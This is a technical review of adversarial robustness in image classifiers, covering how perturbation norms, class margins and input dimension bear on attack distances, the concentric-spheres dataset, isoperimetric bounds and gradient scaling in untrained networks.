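# Margin, input dimension and the adversarial robustness of neural networks

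## Perturbation size, margin and dimension

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give the wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible change to a test image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily, and that images made to fool one network often fooled others with different layers or training data.

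Some explanations of why such a small change can alter a network's classification are based on the number of coordinates in the input. An image has thousands of them, and a tiny change to each may add up to a large effect. Other explanations are based on distance. A small change is enough wherever the network's boundary between two classes is close to the data, and the gap between the classes limits how far away any network can keep its boundary. The two kinds of explanation are easy to confuse, partly because researchers measure perturbations in units that depend on the number of coordinates.

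### Units

An input x is a point in d-dimensional space, where d is the *input dimension*. For a colour image, d is three times the number of pixels, so a 32×32 image has d = 3,072. A classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, and the surface between regions is its decision boundary. The *minimal perturbation* of x is the smallest change δ that moves x into a region with a different label.

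Which perturbation is smallest depends on the norm used to measure it. The l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, also lists l0, the number of coordinates changed, and l1, the sum of the absolute changes. A model can be robust in one norm and not in another. For example, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model robust to dense changes across the whole input may be much weaker against changes to a few pixels.

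There is also the *per-pixel perturbation*, which is the l2 norm divided by √d. Its square is the mean squared error between the two images. For any change δ,

‖δ‖₂ / √d ≤ ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

The left side is an equality when every coordinate changes by the same amount, and the right side is an equality when only one coordinate changes. At d = 10,000, the two bounds differ by a factor of 100. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a perturbation with an l2 norm of 1 could shift every pixel by 0.01, which few people would notice, or change a single pixel from black to white.

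*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead divides the l2 norm of the perturbation by the l2 norm of the image. For images of a given brightness, the image norm grows like √d, so this ratio behaves much like a per-pixel measure.

### Class separation, linear margin and learned margin

*Class separation* is the distance between the closest two points of different classes. It belongs to the data alone. (Xiong and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to measure separation on a real dataset; the closest pair is the strictest choice.)

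The *linear margin* is also a property of the data. It is half the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes, where the convex hull of a class is the set of all weighted averages of its points. This equals the distance from the best separating hyperplane to the nearest data point. Some papers report the full distance between the hulls instead.

The *learned margin* of a data point is its distance to the boundary that a particular network has learned. It equals the size of the point's minimal perturbation and depends on the training as well as the data.

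Class separation limits both the linear margin and the learned margin. The linear margin is at most half the class separation, because the hulls contain the data points and so can't be further apart than the points are. For the learned margin, take the closest pair of opposite points and suppose the network labels both correctly. The label stays constant inside a ball around each point whose radius is the learned margin there. The two balls have different labels and can't overlap, so their radii add up to at most the class separation, and at least one radius is no more than half of it. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest data point reaches this limit, since its boundary is at least half the class separation away from every data point.

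Below the ceiling, the three quantities can differ greatly. If one class lies at −1 and +1 on a line and the other at 0, the class separation is 1, but no single threshold separates the classes, so there is no linear margin.

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge et al., 2021) gives an example in which the gap between class separation and linear margin depends on dimension. One class is a grey image (all zeros) with a single white pixel (+1), and the other is a grey image with a single black pixel (−1) in the same place. The two images are 2 apart and the linear margin is 1. If the dot can instead be at any of the d pixels, each class has d images. The closest images from opposite classes then have their dots in different places and are √2 apart, whatever d is. But the linear margin falls to 1/√d, because the average white-dot image has 1/d in every pixel, the average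 black-dot image has −1/d, and these averages are only 2/√d apart. With 10,000 pixels, the class separation is still 1.41 and the linear margin is 0.01.

The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of directions in which the data vary, and the *codimension* (or dimension gap) is the input dimension minus the intrinsic dimension. If images have 3,072 coordinates and a class of them varies in 50 directions, its codimension is 3,022. The training data hardly constrain the boundary in those 3,022 directions, so the learned margin can fall short.

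Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed that a decision boundary can lie close to the data without losing accuracy. In the simplest case, the data lie on a flat sheet, with one class on the left half and the other on the right, and the boundary is perpendicular to the sheet. Tilting the boundary about the line where it meets the sheet leaves every point's label unchanged, but a short step off the sheet now crosses the boundary. The distance from each point to the boundary shrinks by the cosine of the tilt. Real data are not perfectly flat, so Tanay and Griffin also computed a case with a variance of 1 along the sheet and one millionth perpendicular to it. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the points, so test accuracy would barely change. By the cosine relation, the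 typical distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth of what it was.

### Distances for a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes w·x + b, where w is a vector of d weights and b is a constant, and assigns the label by the sign of the result. The smallest perturbation that moves an input x to the decision boundary is the shortest r that satisfies w·r = −(w·x + b).

In l2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖r‖₂. So every r that reaches the boundary has

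‖r‖₂ ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂,

and the perturbation that points straight along w attains this bound. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give it in closed form: r = −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖₂².

In l-infinity the matching inequality is Hölder's, |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖₁ ‖r‖∞, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The distance is therefore

‖r‖∞ ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁,

and the best perturbation changes every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Both formulas ignore the limits on pixel values. If the altered image must also stay between 0 and 1 in every coordinate, the true minimum can only be larger.

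### The argument of 2014

The best-known argument that dimension matters uses the l-infinity formula. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) begins by noting that digital images often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A sensible classifier should not distinguish two images that differ by less than that at every pixel. But if an attacker adds ε to each coordinate with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each coordinate with a negative one, the output w·x + b changes by ε‖w‖₁ = εmd, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. For a given m, this change grows in proportion to d, even though the l-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε.

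Goodfellow and colleagues then proposed that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them. Their fast gradient sign method changes every input coordinate by ε in a single step, each in the direction that raises the network's loss. With ε = 0.007, about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, the method changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave a photograph.

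The algebra is right, but the conclusion about dimension assumes that the average weight magnitude m stays constant as d grows, and that the output the perturbation has to overcome, |w·x + b|, does not grow with d. The l-infinity distance to the boundary is |w·x + b| / (md), so m alone does not determine it. For example, multiplying w and b by ten makes m ten times larger but does not move the boundary.

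Tanay and Griffin objected two years later that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image gets larger, w·x also grows with d, so the ratio of the perturbation's effect to w·x stays constant. They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s from the MNIST dataset, at 28×28 pixels and enlarged to 200×200. Flipping a linear classifier's prediction on 99% of the test digits required an l2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

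Extending the argument from linear models to networks raises further problems. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the local-linearity assumption on trained networks by counting the linear pieces in a network's output along a line leading away from an input. If the assumption held, an image and its fast-gradient counterpart would lie on the same piece. They did not, and the adversarial direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. This is evidence against the linear explanation of why the fast gradient sign method works, though the method still works as an attack. In a network, m also may not stay constant as the input dimension grows, because the growth of gradients with dimension depends on how the weights scale with the number of inputs.

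### One example in three units

Suppose each class is a single point, its mean. In the first arrangement the means are +a and −a in every coordinate. In the second they are +a and −a in one coordinate and equal in all the others. The best linear boundary lies halfway between the means, with equal weights everywhere in the first arrangement and a single non-zero weight in the second. The formulas then give these distances from a mean to the boundary:

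| Class means differ in | d | l2 | l-infinity | per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every coordinate | 100 | 10a | a | a |
| every coordinate | 10,000 | 100a | a | a |
| one coordinate | 100 | a | a | 0.1a |
| one coordinate | 10,000 | a | a | 0.01a |

Whether robustness falls with dimension depends on how the classes differ and on the unit of measurement. When the classes differ in every coordinate, robustness rises tenfold in l2 and stays constant per pixel and in l-infinity. When they differ in only one coordinate, it falls tenfold when measured per pixel and stays constant in l2 and l-infinity. A paper that reported only one unit could therefore conclude that robustness rises, falls or stays constant.

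The 2014 mechanism has no effect here because the average weight shrinks as fast as the dimension d grows. If each classifier is scaled to output +1 and −1 at the two means, the average weight m is 1/(ad) in both arrangements, so the product md stays at 1/a.

The mechanism does appear if the l2 distance stays at a while the difference spreads over all coordinates, a/√d in each. The l-infinity distance then falls from 0.1a at d = 100 to 0.01a at d = 10,000, in proportion to 1/√d rather than 1/d. A decrease by the full factor of d requires a worse boundary. This happens, for example, when the classes differ in one coordinate, as in the lower half of the table, but the classifier has weights of equal size on every coordinate. Its l-infinity distance is a/d, or 0.0001a at d = 10,000, although the data allow a margin of a. The strong form of the argument therefore describes a classifier that puts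 weight on coordinates that carry no information about the class. Whether trained networks do that has to be tested empirically, because it doesn't follow from the dimension alone.

Tanay and Griffin built an image problem close to the first arrangement. Each image is 100×100, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the noisy half. The nearest point on its boundary to any image has a mid-grey right half. Reaching it takes a clearly visible change of 0.5 in each of 5,000 pixels, with an l2 length of about 35. There is therefore no adversarial example in the usual sense, even though the input has 10,000 dimensions and the classifier is linear.

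### What attacks measure

No formula gives the distance from an input to a deep network's decision boundary, so researchers search for it with attacks. *AttackBench* (2024) distinguishes two kinds. A fixed-budget attack takes a maximum perturbation size and searches for the most damaging change within that limit. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label, which is harder but is the problem that matters for measuring margins.

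DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack that follows directly from the linear formula. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total step by 2% to make sure the final point is across the network's decision boundary.

Any perturbation that an attack returns has changed the label, so its length is an upper bound on the length of the minimal perturbation, but it can easily be longer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their attack, DeepFool, is not guaranteed to find the minimum. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) confirmed that it falls short by showing that its perturbations generally don't meet the decision boundary at a right angle, as a minimal l2 perturbation does. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019)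 found that attacks available at the time sometimes drastically overestimated the size of the minimal perturbation.

The gap between this bound and the true minimum can be measured only on very small networks, because computing the minimum exactly is NP-complete. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured it for an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. The exact solver finished 38 of 90 l-infinity problems. On those 38, the distance found by a strong attack averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. In many individual instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the attack distance, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. On larger networks, one can instead prove lower bounds on the minimum. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness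 Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) obtained lower bounds 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack distance, which leaves a wide interval in which the true minimum could lie.

Current practice is to run many attacks and keep the shortest perturbation that any of them finds for each image, as Scionis and colleagues do. They plot the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly against the allowed perturbation size, because the curves of two models can cross. When they ranked defences on the CIFAR-10 image dataset at l2 sizes other than the usual reference size, 17 of them moved by at least five places. The shortest perturbation found is still an upper bound on the true minimum, though a tighter one than a single attack gives. If an attack gets worse as d grows, high-dimensional networks will therefore look more robust than they are.

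### Separating margin from dimension

Comparisons between ordinary benchmarks can't separate the effect of margin from that of input dimension. In 2015 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the average minimal perturbation, as a fraction of the image's l2 norm, at 0.2 for a network on MNIST (784 coordinates), 0.023 for one on CIFAR-10 (3,072) and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet on the much larger photographs of ImageNet. The fraction falls about a hundredfold as dimension grows, but the images, the number of classes and the networks also change, and so, presumably, do the margins. Xiong and colleagues observe that these properties are hard to vary independently, since removing coordinates also removes features that distinguish the classes.

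Synthetic data avoid this problem. An experimenter can hold the available margin fixed, raise d, and measure the learned margin. If the learned margin shrinks, dimension has an effect that the available margin doesn't explain. A second experiment can hold d fixed and shrink the available margin to see whether the learned margin follows. Both experiments need a precise definition of "fixed". The linear margin can still fall like 1/√d when the class separation is fixed, as the dot images show, and the l-infinity margin can do the same when the l2 margin is fixed.

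## Two concentric spheres with a fixed gap

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also titled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, builds a dataset whose two classes are the surfaces of concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. Each input is equally likely to come from either sphere and can lie anywhere on it. The closest points of opposite classes are 0.3 apart whatever the input dimension d. There is no linear margin, because the convex hull of the outer sphere contains the inner one. But a spherical boundary at radius 1.15 classifies every point correctly and is 0.15 from all of them, and no classifier can give every point a larger learned margin.

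Gilmer and colleagues chose the radius of 1.3 arbitrarily and did not vary it, so their experiments test the effect of dimension at only one gap size.

### Networks trained on the spheres

In the main experiment, d was 500. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden units on 50 million points, then drew 10 million new points from each sphere. The network classified all 20 million correctly.

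They then searched for errors with an attack that keeps each point on its sphere, so its true label never changes. The attack takes small gradient steps that raise the loss and rescales the point to its original radius after each step. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, it reached an error after an average distance of 0.18. The nearest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was much farther apart, at 1.25.

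When they repeated the training at lower dimensions, the attack found no errors below d = 100, which doesn't prove there were none. At d = 100 the average distance settled at about 0.7.

These are distances to an error on the same sphere, not minimal perturbations. An attacker who may leave the sphere needs to move at most 0.15, even against the ideal boundary. Crossing that boundary changes the prediction, but the resulting point lies between the spheres and has no true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, call these two definitions "prediction change" and "error region". The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues uses the error-region definition.

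### Why a small error region is close to most points

Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and let μ be the fraction of the sphere that E covers. For any classifier, the theorem limits the average distance from a random point to E in terms of μ and d alone.

The proof first finds the shape of E that keeps errors as far away as possible. The points within a distance ε of E form its ε-expansion. Of all sets of a given size, a spherical cap, the part of a sphere on one side of a plane, has the smallest ε-expansion for every ε. This is the isoperimetric inequality for spheres, which *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) applies to the same dataset. So at least as many points lie within ε of E as within ε of a cap of the same size, and it's enough to work out the distance for a cap.

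Put the centre of the cap on the first coordinate axis, so that the cap consists of the points with x₁ > t. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so x₁² averages 1/d. When d is large, x₁ is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The cap therefore covers a fraction μ of the sphere when

t = α/√d, with α = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For an error rate of 1%, α is 2.33.

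Half of all points have x₁ above 0. A point with x₁ = 0 has to travel a distance of about t to reach the cap, since a short step towards the pole raises x₁ by about the length of the step. So at least half of all points lie within about

α/√d

of an error. The average distance is almost the same when μ is small. (The proof sketch in the paper has an extra factor of √2, which the curve its authors plotted omits and the direct calculation doesn't produce.) Points on the far side of the equator are only slightly worse off: at a 1% error rate, 99% of all points are within 4.65/√d of an error.

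In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface is near the equator, so a cap has to extend almost to the equator to cover 1% of it. A globe gives the wrong intuition because a cap covering 1% of its surface stays near the pole.

The normal approximation is a convenience. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, give an explicit bound for a set that covers half the sphere: its ε-expansion covers at least

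1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

At d = 500 and ε = 0.15 this is 99.8%.

The table gives the limit for the median point at a 1% error rate, then the error rate at which the limit equals 0.15, the distance to the ideal boundary.

| d | Median distance to an error, at most (1% error rate) | Error rate at which this limit is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 14% |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.04% |
| 5,000 | 0.033 | about 10⁻²⁶ |

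At a 1% error rate, the limit drops below 0.15 once the dimension d exceeds about 240. The gap constrains robustness more tightly than the errors do below that dimension, and less tightly above it.

For the median distance to stay at a fixed r, the error rate can be at most 1 − Φ(r√d), which shrinks roughly like exp(−r²d/2). At d = 5,000, no test set could confirm that a classifier had reached the required rate. In any fixed dimension, reducing the error rate from 1% to about 1 in 600,000 only doubles the limit on the median distance.

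### How close trained networks come to the limit

Gilmer and colleagues compared 60 trained networks with this limit at d = 500. The networks had three architectures, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and were trained on anywhere from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Wherever the error rate was high enough to estimate from a million samples, the measured distance was close to the limit. The networks' errors were therefore about as far from typical points as their error rates allowed, and changing the shape of the boundary without lowering the error rate would have increased that distance only slightly.

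That comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, for which the match seems to be looser. A network that makes no errors on 10 million samples from the inner sphere has an error rate below about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. The limit at that rate is at least 0.22, while the two-layer network's measured distance was 0.18.

The comparison between dimensions doesn't test the formula cleanly either. From d = 100 to d = 500, the measured distance fell almost fourfold, from 0.7 to 0.18, but the factor of 1/√d accounts for only a 2.2-fold fall, presumably because the same amount of training left a higher error rate in the higher dimension.

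### Classifiers with no errors

If μ is zero, E is empty and the theorem has no content. Gilmer and colleagues showed that training can reach this case. Their "quadratic network" squares the output of each hidden unit and adds up the results, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1,

where z is the input after a rotation. The network makes no errors exactly when every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. With 1,000 hidden units and 50 million training points at d = 500, all 500 coefficients ended up in that range.

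The ideal boundary classifies every point on both spheres correctly, and the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction is 0.15, whatever the input dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the paper as showing that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier, but the theorem doesn't prove this. The gap sets the maximum robustness, and the dimension determines how much of it is lost at a given error rate.

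Training can easily leave some errors, however. When Gilmer and colleagues limited the training set to a million points, the quadratic network still classified 20 million new points correctly, but most of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. (The paper gives 325 of 500 in one place and 394 in another, with estimated error rates of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹.) The network can be this accurate because Σ αᵢzᵢ² is a weighted average of the coefficients, and for a typical point on the inner sphere the weights are spread over all 500, so coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small. Errors occur only at the extremely rare points that lie unusually close to a few of the axes with out-of-range coefficients. The cancellation improves with dimension. Gilmer and colleagues estimate that at d = 2,000 a classifier of this kind could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an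 error rate of 10⁻¹⁴.

They also started the network from a setting with no errors and continued training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. The training objective averages over points, so it gives almost no weight to errors this rare.

The nearest-neighbour rule keeps its decision boundary far from the training data, but *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that it still fails on the outer sphere. Two random points on that sphere are about 1.3√2 = 1.84 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one. So unless the training set is enormous, the nearest neighbour of a new outer point belongs to the wrong class. Because distances within each sphere are almost constant, the same paper is able to construct a feature that separates the classes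 almost perfectly, even under attack, from a modest amount of data. High dimension therefore does not rule out a robust classifier here, though standard training may not find one.

### Other distributions

Shafahi and colleagues use the isoperimetric inequality in a way that doesn't require the classifier to make errors. Their classes share a single sphere, and they prove a counterpart for classes spread over a cube. Suppose a classifier assigns at most half the sphere to some class, and the density of that class is nowhere more than V times the uniform density. Then a random point of the class is either misclassified or within ε of a different label with probability at least

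1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

If two classes fill opposite hemispheres, V is 2, and at d = 500 at least 99.5% of points are within 0.15 of the other label or already misclassified. But these classes touch at the equator, so their class separation is zero. Removing every point less than 0.15 from the dividing plane leaves a gap of 0.3, as in the two-sphere dataset. Each class then covers about 1/2,500 of the sphere, so V is about 2,500 and the bound is negative, which guarantees nothing. The dividing plane is at least 0.15 from every remaining point. Assuming that V is bounded in high dimensions amounts to assuming that there is no such gap.

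Real images may not concentrate like points on a sphere. A sphere has equal variance in every direction, whereas most of the variance in MNIST is in its first 100 principal directions. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set containing 1% of the MNIST digits that was as far as possible from the rest. They separated the set with a plane perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most, and the average l2 distance to it was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance to the nearest error of 1.3. An adversarially trained network had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but an average distance of about 5.0. The error rate on MNIST therefore does not require errors to be as close as an ordinary network's are.

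Later work has reached similar conclusions. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated concentration from samples and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, presents the sphere bound as a warning about geometry and says the bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

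### Random noise and worst-case directions

Random noise seldom hits these errors, even though they are so close, because a random unit vector has a component of only about 1/√d along any fixed direction. The same fact explains why caps reach down to the equator.

If a flat boundary is at distance r from an input, a step of length s in a random direction moves the input only about s/√d towards or away from the boundary, so reaching it takes a step of about r√d. For a 32×32 colour image, √d is about 55. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derived this √d factor for linear classifiers. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended it to boundaries with sufficiently low curvature and to an attacker who can choose the best direction within a random m-dimensional subspace. This attacker needs about √(d/m) times the minimal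 perturbation, or about 10 times when m is 1% of d.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) extends the sphere argument to Gaussian noise, using the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, in which half-spaces replace caps. If a network misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, where the noise has standard deviation σ per coordinate, then at least half of the copies are within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. With σ = 0.1, d = 3,072 and a 1% error rate, the noise has length about 5.5, but the typical noisy copy is at most 0.23 from an error.

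Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved how rarely noise succeeds. If a flat boundary is ε from an input and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius δ, the chance of crossing is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2).

For noise twice as long as the minimal perturbation, at d = 3,072, this is about 10⁻¹⁹².

They also analysed a dataset of two overlapping balls of radius 1, with centres at −ε and +ε on one axis and a flat boundary halfway between the centres. For ε = 0.1, d = 3,072 and points spread uniformly in each ball, their bounds imply that the classifier mislabels at most 1 point in 10 million and that almost every point is within 0.2 of the boundary. Yet random noise from a ball of radius 0.2 causes an error at most about twice in 100,000 tries. A linear classifier can therefore be accurate and robust to noise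 but still vulnerable to attack.

To measure the difference on images, Sutton and colleagues searched along the gradient of the loss for an adversarial perturbation of each image. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations from balls with radii of 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the adversarial one. On the three smaller datasets they trained a separate network for each pair of classes, and the figures are medians over a selection of pairs. The last three columns give the share of attackable test images for which at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations changed the label.

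| Dataset | d | Attackable | Noise ×2 | Noise ×5 | Noise ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Noise is much less effective than an attack, but at ten times the length it succeeds far more often than the flat-boundary formula predicts. On CIFAR-10 the formula gives at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance that any of 2,000 tries succeeds, and the observed share was 41%. Either the boundaries curve towards the images or the attack overestimated the minimal perturbation. The second is quite likely, because the attack searched along only one direction per image.

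The margin is part of the reason random testing can miss the vulnerability. Sutton and colleagues showed this with two half-balls whose flat faces are parallel. The chance that noise of a fixed length changes a label falls exponentially with d if there is a gap between the faces, but does not fall to zero if they touch. When they touch, typical points are only about 1/√d from the boundary, and the noise also moves them about 1/√d towards or away from it. Noise of length 1 then changes the label in about a quarter of tries at any large d.

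Training on noisy images did little to help either. On CIFAR-10, even large noise left most images attackable, and it lowered accuracy.

Sutton and colleagues inferred that the boundary is close to an image in only "one or a few specific adversarial directions". Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found many more. For 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between these axes too. With an ordinarily trained network, even the fiftieth perturbation was too small to notice. This is compatible with random noise failing to fool the network, because 50 directions are still few compared with 3,072. A random vector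 has only about 13% of its length inside a given 50-dimensional subspace, so most of the noise lies in directions where the boundary may be much further away.

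## Untrained networks and the effect of input dimension

A network with random weights has not been trained on any data, so the margin between the classes can't affect how close its decision boundary is to an input. If such a network becomes easier to attack as the input dimension d grows, the cause must be in the weights. Standard initialisation schemes draw each weight from a distribution with mean 0 and variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs its neuron receives, which keeps the signal about the same size from layer to layer.

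### One neuron with random weights

The simplest case is a single neuron that takes in all d pixels, with weights of variance 1/d. Suppose the pixels of an image x have a root-mean-square value of 1, so that ‖x‖₂ = √d. The output w·x is a sum of d random terms that mostly cancel, and its typical size is about 1 whatever d is. The fast gradient sign method avoids this cancellation. The average weight has magnitude 0.8/√d, so a change of ε per pixel alters the output by

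ε‖w‖₁ ≈ 0.8 ε√d.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) used this scaling to correct Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 prediction that the effect of a perturbation grows in proportion to d. With standard initial weights, it grows only as √d. Tanay and Griffin's objection that w·x grows as fast as the perturbation's effect doesn't apply to random weights, because the terms of w·x cancel and those of the perturbation's effect do not.

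For the median image, the distance to the boundary is:

| d | l2 | l-infinity | per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.67 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| 3,072 | 0.67 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| 150,528 | 0.67 | 0.0022 | 0.0017 |

The l2 distance is the same at every d, while the other two fall as 1/√d.

### Why the architecture hardly matters

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same scaling holds for almost any network of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. The derivative of the output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or nothing if a ReLU along it outputs zero.

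To find the typical size of this sum, square it and average over the random weights. Products of two different paths average to zero, because the weights have mean 0, so only the squares of single paths remain. In a ReLU network, a neuron with n inputs usually starts with weights of variance 2/n, and its ReLU outputs zero about half the time. Each neuron on a path therefore contributes a factor of

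2/n × 1/2 = 1/n.

A random walk backwards from the output chooses one of the n inputs at random at every neuron. The probability that it takes a given path is the product of the factors 1/n along that path. Every walk ends at some pixel, so the probabilities of all paths add up to 1. The squared l2 norm of the gradient therefore averages 1, whatever the depth, layer widths or input dimension.

In a fully connected network all pixels are equivalent, so each derivative has a mean square of 1/d and a typical size of 1/√d. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of all d derivatives, so it is proportional to √d. The same is true of convolutional networks, except for small effects at the edges of the image.

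Average pooling, which replaces a block of a values by their mean, is an exception to this pattern. Its weights are fixed at 1/a, whereas random weights would be about 1/√a in size, so each pooling layer divides the gradient by √a. If average pooling alone reduced the image to one value per channel, the gradient's l1 norm would not grow with d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 networks per design. Networks with average pooling were about as accurate as networks that shrank the image in other ways. They were also more robust, though less so than the theorem predicts. Training had raised their gradients about tenfold. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also fall outside the theorem.

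### The size of the attack

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues approximate the damage from an attack by the first-order rise in the network's loss. An attack of size ε in the lp norm can raise the loss by

ε‖∇L‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

So an l-infinity attack depends on the l1 norm of the gradient, and an l2 attack on its l2 norm. At initialisation, the loss gradient scales with d in the same way as the output gradient.

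They then let the attacker's budget grow with dimension, as ε_p = ε_∞ d^(1/p), which keeps the average change per pixel constant. It also keeps the ratio of ‖x‖₂ to ‖δ‖₂ constant, because ‖x‖₂ grows like √d too. The effect of this choice is easiest to see beside a budget that stays the same:

| Attack norm | Budget at a constant change per pixel | Gradient norm | Damage with that budget | Damage with a fixed budget |
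|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | constant | √d | √d | √d |
| l2 | √d | constant | √d | constant |
| l1 | d | 1/√d | √d | 1/√d |

The claim that vulnerability grows as √d in every norm depends on scaling the perturbation budget with input dimension. With a fixed l2 budget, input dimension has no first-order effect on an untrained network's vulnerability.

### Trained networks on resized images

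To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels. The largest images have 196,608 coordinates instead of 3,072, so √d is eight times larger, but enlarging the images adds no information. They trained one convolutional network for each combination of image size and adversarial training strength. In adversarial training, a network learns from images that an attack has altered to raise the loss. They gave all the networks the same number of parameters and spaced out the filters on larger images to cover the same part of the picture. The test attack took repeated gradient steps and could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, about a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

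After ordinary training, the average l1 norm of the loss gradient on test images grew in proportion to √d, and the attack changed the labels of more images as d rose. Accuracy without an attack was the same at all four sizes.

This loss of robustness is not inherent in the data. A network could average each block of copied pixels and classify the result, and its l-infinity robustness would be the same at every size. Ordinary training didn't produce such a network, although Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers kept their robustness per pixel on enlarged digits.

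Adversarial training weakened the dependence of vulnerability on d and, at high enough strength, removed it. As the strength increased, accuracy hardly changed until about the point where the dependence had almost disappeared, and then it began to fall. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was essentially the same at all four image sizes, as if the networks had first shrunk the images back to 32×32.

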